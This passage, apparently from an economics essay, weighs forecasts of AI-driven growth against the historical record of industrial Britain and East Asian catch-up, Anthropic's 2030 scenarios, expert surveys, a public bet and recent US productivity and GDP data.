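A more serious problem is that he compares single years, whereas industrial Britain was remarkable because its growth continued. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015), in *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline*, assembled yearly data for six countries. They reject the idea that living standards never grew in the long run before industrialisation, but confirm that sustained growth is recent. Economists who study accelerations today usually look for persistence. SUERF's *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* also measures growth against a country's own average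 and standard deviation, but it requires at least eight years of fast growth.

Persistence matters because good and bad years tended to cancel out. Crafts and Mills describe British output as returning to trend after each shock, with the trend itself changing only occasionally. If output was typically 5% above or below trend, such deviations would change average growth over the 63 years from 1850 to 1913 by only about 0.1 percentage points. The actual rise of 0.95 points was far larger, even though single years of 1% growth were ordinary. Someone in 1700 had seen many good years, but had never seen them continue for two generations while the population grew rapidly.

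The estimate of 2.8% holds up better than the comparison of single years. Modern output also tends to return to its trend, as American output did after the Great Depression, so in both periods long-run averages vary much less than yearly growth. If the averages are steadier by a similar factor in each period, that factor cancels out and the estimate stays about the same.

Clancy is therefore right that a fifteenfold rise from almost nothing is a poor guide for an economy already growing 2% a year. But 2.8% isn't an upper limit. Even Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. That would be 2 or 3 percentage points faster than today, a bigger rise than Britain's.

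### A revolution at 2.3% a year

Even at its fastest, industrial Britain's economy grew only slightly faster than the American economy has this century. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, points out that total British output grew about 2.3% a year in the strongest period, when Dickens and Marx were writing in London. American output grew 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2025. More than half of the British growth came from a rising population, since output per person grew only about 1% a year.

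This shows that a technological revolution can transform a society without producing growth rates that look unusual today. It doesn't refute the argument from precedent, which is about how much growth changed rather than the rate it reached. Growth of 2.3% was extraordinary compared with what came before.

In *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point in response to a prediction that AI could raise American growth to more than 20% within ten years. Electricity and mass consumption changed daily life within about fifty years of 1870, but he knew of no extreme figures for output or productivity from that period.

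Even with DeLong's more generous allowance for new goods, Britain's fastest growth would be only about 3% a year.

### The fastest growth on record

Growth has been much faster in countries that were catching up. Japanese output per person grew more than 8% a year between 1950 and 1970. South Korea's total output grew roughly 8% a year from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s, and China's economy grew nearly 10% a year, according to official figures, for three decades after its reforms began in 1978. At 10% a year, an economy becomes 17 times larger in thirty years.

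These cases show that people can build factories, roads and cities, and move from farms into new jobs, several times faster than they do in a typical rich country, so America's 2% growth rate is not a limit on how fast a society can physically change. The East Asian record suggests that if AI produced a steady supply of well-tested new products and production methods, a country might adopt them fast enough to grow 8 or 10% a year.

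But Japan could copy methods that already worked in richer countries. About 5.6 percentage points of its yearly growth came from closing the gap with America. Japan started at a fifth of the American level, so at that pace it would have caught up in about 30 years and then grown only as fast as the frontier. In fact, its growth slowed well before then.

The richest economies have no richer country to copy, so AI would have to invent new methods about as fast as Japan adopted existing ones. That is much harder than copying, because inventors also have to find out which ideas fail. Having good methods available isn't enough to produce growth, either. As Halperin notes, Japan and South Korea were about as poor around 1900 as sub-Saharan Africa is today, while Nigeria, which could have copied the same richer countries, has never had much sustained growth.

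Fast-growing countries could also sell their products to richer customers abroad and import machines they didn't yet know how to make. The world as a whole can't do either, and its fastest growth was about 5% a year, in the 1960s.

Not all double-digit growth comes from industrialising. Werker (2012) found that countries growing this fast tended to score worse on governance and the business environment. He thought Liberia could join them with continued aid, foreign investment and a rapid increase in natural resource production, but warned that it would be hard to turn this "unearned income" into sustainable growth. A country that discovers oil may grow very fast, but its growth provides little evidence of how fast technology can raise output.

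Even the best East Asian record is far below 30% a year, and simply investing more would not close the gap. For capital to grow as fast as output, the share of output invested has to be:

investment share = capital / output × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

Jones and Tonetti start with a capital-output ratio of 2.5 and 5% depreciation. With those values, an economy must invest 17.5% of its output to grow 2% a year. Growing 10% a year would take 37.5%, a high share but close to what China has managed. Growing 30% would take 87.5%, leaving only 12.5% for consumption. Avoiding this would require much more productive capital, and no country's experience shows that this is possible.

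### One event with disputed causes

Britain is a single case, and historians picked it because its growth lasted. Dutch growth in the sixteenth century and Chinese technical progress under the Song dynasty could also have looked like the start of a sustained acceleration. Someone who predicted in 1600 that Dutch growth would fade would have been right. Together, the three cases show that sustained accelerations are possible but rare.

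We could learn more from this one case if we knew why it happened. Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, describes productivity growth rising from near zero to almost 1% a year, apparently within fifty years of 1800, and says the event has "defied simple economic explanations". The evidence from wages and population suggests a much earlier start, so economists also disagree about when the acceleration they are trying to explain began.

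Allen attributes the acceleration to Britain's high wages and cheap coal. The economic historian Joel Mokyr instead emphasises Britain's many skilled mechanics, who could build, repair and improve the machines. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2026), in *Fighting for Growth*, found evidence for both explanations in the wars with France, when more than 10% of men served in the armed forces.

Their study uses differences in sea depth along the coast. Warships needed deep water to anchor, so the navy could recruit more easily in parishes near deep water, for reasons unrelated to farming. Smith (2026), in *Labor shortages and industrial advancement*, gives the example of Lesbury, on the deep North Sea, and North Ferriby, on the shallow Humber estuary. The two parishes were similar in 1801, but Lesbury later had four labour-saving farm machines and North Ferriby had one.

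The researchers identified nearly 4,900 farm machines in newspaper advertisements. Places where the navy recruited heavily had more threshing machines and other labour-saving equipment, but not more equipment of other kinds. The effect appears larger where mechanical skills were more common. This is good evidence that a shortage of workers led farmers to adopt machines. It doesn't explain why British inventors kept producing better ones for another century, which matters more for whether the acceleration could happen again.

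Coal may have mattered more than wages. In a model by Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017), an economy is more likely to industrialise if wood is scarce relative to coal or if population grows quickly. With plentiful wood and slow population growth, industrialisation can come later or never happen. The model produces plausible results for 1560 to 1900, but this doesn't show that history would have gone differently if England had had more wood.

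These explanations have different implications for AI. If the acceleration depended on scarce skilled mechanics, AI that could do engineering work might supply their skills almost without limit. If expensive labour led people to invent machines, cheap AI labour could weaken the incentive to find further ways of saving work. If growth accelerated because coal replaced scarce land, the closest parallel would be machines replacing scarce human labour.

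*Explosive growth from substitution* develops this last parallel. Labour has a much larger share of production costs than land does, so removing the limit on labour could have a larger effect. But British growth per person reached only about 1% a year after coal had loosened the limit on land, and coal already supplied half the country's energy by 1700. The parallel supports the idea that replacing a scarce input can raise growth, but it gives no reason to expect growth of 20% or 30% a year.

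Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on how fast AI workers could multiply and take over tasks, so it doesn't depend on what happened in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

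## Forecasts of growth with advanced AI, and the record so far

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year to total growth of 30% a year or more. The highest come mostly from people who work in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could raise growth to around 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas, who quote both, consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

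They also quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would require growth of only about 15% a year.

### Where the forecasts differ

The economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). They include work by the academic economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Anton Korinek with various co-authors, and by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the IMF, the OECD, Goldman Sachs and Epoch AI.

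| Forecast | Points a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | American TFP over ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | American productivity and GDP to 2035 |
| IMF (2025) | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | American TFP over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68–1.3 | Productivity over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | American output per worker, after wide adoption |
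| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | Output, if AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 30 | World output by 2035 |

The last two figures are total growth rates, while the others are additions to growth. Epoch AI's number comes from a model's default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by about 0.7% over ten years. He assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He multiplies this by an assumed 27% saving in labour costs on each task and by labour's share of total costs, which is a little over half. If AI could affect half of all tasks, firms used it on half of those and it halved the labour cost, the same calculation would give about 7%. His figures for how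 much AI can do date from 2023 and 2024, so they are probably too low for today's systems.

Forecasters also draw on different parts of history. Aghion and Bunel got their 1.3 points by assuming that AI will do as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points by comparing it with the American computer boom. Goldman Sachs assumed that productivity booms start about twenty years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted it. Tamay Besiroglu argues in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that farming and industry both brought large accelerations, so another would be "something of a historical norm". Forecasters who compare AI with electricity or computers therefore tend to expect about one extra point of growth, while comparisons with the start of farming or industry allow a very wide range of forecasts.

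### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, worked out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper. All three of its scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14% of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. A rough version of the calculation is:

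gain in TFP ≈ share of work AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain per task × labour's share of income

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
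| GDP growth over the last 12 months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, the rough formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 14%, close to the full model's 13.4%. (The 0.8 is the 123% gain expressed as a logarithm.) GDP rises more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable. By the end of the extreme scenario, there is 56% more capital than there would have been without AI.

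Acemoglu used much the same arithmetic, so the lowest forecast and one of the highest differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI will do and how well it will do it, and we can check both assumptions.

The 15.4% growth rate is less like the explosive growth of the ideas loop than it looks. GDP in the extreme scenario grows by 40% in three and a half years, an average of about 10% a year, and the rate reaches 15.4% only at the end. Nearly all of this growth comes from AI taking over existing office work. Faster research adds well under 1% to output per worker by 2030, though the researchers think this is probably too low because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. The model also leaves out robots and stops at 2030. Growth could fade once AI had taken over most office work, or continue if machines then learned to do physical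 work.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's public summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, compares the modest scenario to the internet and describes the substantial one as bigger than the internet or the railroad. The internet comparison seems too generous, because the modest scenario adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2030, whereas computers and telecoms added 1.5 at their peak. The substantial scenario adds 3.4 points, more than twice that peak.

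### What these rates would mean after 15 years

Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer we expect people to be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 2.5% | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
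| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

They expect most people to choose a lower growth rate when asked this way, because being twice as rich in 15 years already sounds like a lot and takes growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, output per person would rise in 15 years by roughly as much as Britain's did between 1820 and 2016, when it grew elevenfold. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario is about this fast. The paper reports it as 15.4% because it measures growth in logarithms, and that equals 16.6% in ordinary terms.

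Thinking about the size of the economy rather than its growth rate is a good check on casual claims of 15% growth, but it is weaker evidence against double-digit growth arriving eventually. If growth rose steadily from 2% today to 10% in 2041, the economy would then be only about 2.4 times its present size. So someone could find a tenfold rise absurd and still expect double-digit growth within 15 years.

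### The bet

Moll has bet $40,000 on his view against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the parties agreed to in August on X.

MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population count includes only humans, even if official statistics start to include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation, and if MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity.

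At odds of four to one, the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is above 20% and worth offering for anyone who thinks it is lower, so neither side has to be confident. The bet's growth threshold is higher than the 10% that Moll and Imas call extremely unlikely, so Moll could win even if growth reached 12% and proved that claim wrong. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be just high enough for MacAskill to win in 2030.

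### Surveys about AI and surveys about growth

Many experts expect AI to improve substantially but economic growth to change little. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual GDP growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

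On average, the economists thought "moderate or rapid" AI progress was more likely than not, giving it a 61% chance, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. In that range, AI starts to do tasks by itself that now take skilled people days. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study reports that they gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario alone, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. It also reports that they thought this scenario could raise growth a lot.

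A median doesn't reflect unlikely outcomes like this. Suppose an economist thinks there is an 86% chance of 2.2% growth and a 14% chance of 10% growth. Her median forecast is 2.2%, but her average is about 3.3%. So a median of 2.5% is consistent with taking very fast growth seriously.

The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers AI capabilities rather than economic growth. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" with strong track records, and members of the public. It asked them whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no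 more than five times as much as a person.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and superforecasters said 2047. These dates are later than many in the industry expect, partly because the definition covers every such occupation. AI could automate a lot of office work long before it met that standard, so we can't infer from these dates when growth might speed up.

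On one short-term measure, AI had nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast by May. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long humans would take to do the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts thought AI's overall impact by 2040 was most likely to be comparable to that of electricity (35%), but they gave a 24% chance to an impact on the scale of farming and 11% to something even bigger.

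In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers asked 10,980 American adults when AI would do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. They put the answers into their model to estimate growth. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, about the same as in the substantial scenario.

When the earlier study asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, their median forecast was 2.5%. The two surveys used different people and took place months apart, but the gap is large. People may not have worked out what their expectations of AI imply for growth, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out, such as weak demand or financial trouble. Turning a forecast of what AI can do into a forecast of growth requires an economic model, and much of the disagreement is about which model to use.

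Specialists disagree about this step too. In a 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI greatly accelerated AI research. METR reported that some people expect this acceleration to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

### Productivity and GDP so far

American output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. Growth was much faster in that quarter alone, when output per hour rose about 1.2%, an annual rate of 4.9% if that pace lasted a whole year.

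| Period | Growth in American output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Productivity has clearly grown faster than in the slow 2010s, but only about as fast as its average since 1947, and more slowly than in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when it grew roughly 3% a year. The current period began three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic, so AI can't explain all of the improvement.

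We can learn very little from a single quarter. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%, and the bureau raised it to 4.9% a month later. In March 2026 the bureau also cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Revisions like these are as large as the entire yearly effect of AI in several of the low forecasts. If Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points is right, the effect will probably never be visible in these figures.

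Firms can also raise output per hour for a while by working people and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series meant to remove this effect. Frey reports that on this measure output per hour rose only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025, and he contrasts this with the official growth rate of 1.8% for the last quarter. The comparison is a little unfair because one figure covers a year and the other a single quarter. The adjusted series is still better for detecting an effect of AI, but doing so will take several years of data, and Frey's figure predates the strong growth of mid-2026.

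The ordinary ups and downs of GDP growth are also far too big to let anyone tell 2.0% growth from Anthropic's modest 2.4%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of just 0.2% at the end of 2025. In late November, forecasts cited in Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (2026) had growth slowing to 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

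The labour market evidence is mixed. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter despite rapid growth in output. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. We would expect both if AI were replacing workers, but labour's share had been falling for decades before modern AI, and hiring can slow for many reasons.

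### How much of growth is AI investment?

Companies are spending so much on building AI that it is already affecting GDP. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6% (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

Numbers like these can make AI's share of growth look larger than it is, because many of the chips are imported. If a company buys $10 billion of foreign chips for a data centre, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. If investment in AI equipment is 2% of GDP and grows 37.4%, it adds about 0.75 percentage points to growth before imports are subtracted, but less than 0.2 points if three quarters of the equipment comes from abroad.

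Imports have been a large drag on growth. Trade took 1.1 percentage points off second-quarter growth, while consumer spending added 2.3, according to an estimate that was later revised (Batten, 2026, *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate*). Data centres have also been squeezing out home building, according to Rainey (2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). AI investment is clearly supporting growth, but its net contribution is uncertain and probably well below what the headline investment figures suggest.

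This spending reflects companies' expectations of AI rather than its achievements so far. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre is never put to good use.

### Faster AI research

The clearest sign of acceleration so far comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

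Explosive growth through research would have to begin with something like this. This evidence suggests that one part of the loop, from better AI to faster AI research, is already working. It doesn't show that the loop will keep accelerating, or that faster progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to messier work. AI research is also a very small part of the economy, so even if it ran twice as fast, GDP would hardly change until other firms used the better models.

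### What is the extra output for?

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, December 2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that most forecasts consider only what AI will let us produce, and that few economists ask what the higher productivity will be for. She argues that growth comes from meeting needs people still have, so a technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem cheaply. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, although the economy could hardly function without either.

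Korinek and colleagues already model part of this. They assume that cheap AI work can't easily replace other kinds of work, so spending shifts towards whatever remains scarce. Electricity's small share of GDP also doesn't show that it did little for growth, because most of its benefits appear in the output of factories, shops and homes.

But Coyle is right that the forecasts barely account for new kinds of goods, which by DeLong's estimate make up most of the growth in variety since 1800 and most of today's spending. If AI mostly makes existing kinds of reports and software cheaper, people will soon have enough of them, but if it helps discover treatments for diseases that are now incurable, people will want to spend a great deal on them. Models based on today's list of tasks can't distinguish between these outcomes, so their forecasts could be too high or too low.

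### What to watch for by 2030

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios make specific predictions about the start of 2030:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | none | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| TFP growth (% a year) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, office and professional workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

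(Labour's share here covers the whole economy, so it isn't comparable with the 52.7% above.)

The extreme scenario should be easy to recognise, because AI's share of work would have to rise about twentyfold from its mid-2026 level and unemployment would pass its peak after the 2008 financial crisis. Growth above 10% for more than a year or two would support Amodei and count heavily against Moll and Imas. For Aschenbrenner's 30% growth to be plausible in the early 2030s, investment's share of GDP would also need to be rising rapidly by 2030, since an economy can't grow that fast without building an enormous amount of equipment.

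The milder forecasts are harder to tell apart. Three or four years of productivity growth above 3%, confirmed by the San Francisco Fed's series, would suggest that AI is at least as important as the computer and support the substantial scenario or Moll and Imas's 4–5%. Growth of 2% to 2.5% in output per hour would fit the modest scenario, Acemoglu's estimate and Clancy's 2.8% for overall growth about equally well.

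Measuring how much work AI does would help separate them. Acemoglu expected it to affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. If it does much more than that by 2030 and growth is still ordinary, he will have underestimated how far AI spreads but been right about growth, and Moll and Imas's argument about bottlenecks will look stronger. The most informative result would be AI doing about 30% of all work while GDP grows less than 5% a year. Anthropic's extreme scenario has growth of about 15% at that point, and some of Epoch AI's simulations exceed 20%, so both models would need rethinking. If growth is slow only because few firms use AI, fast growth could still come later.
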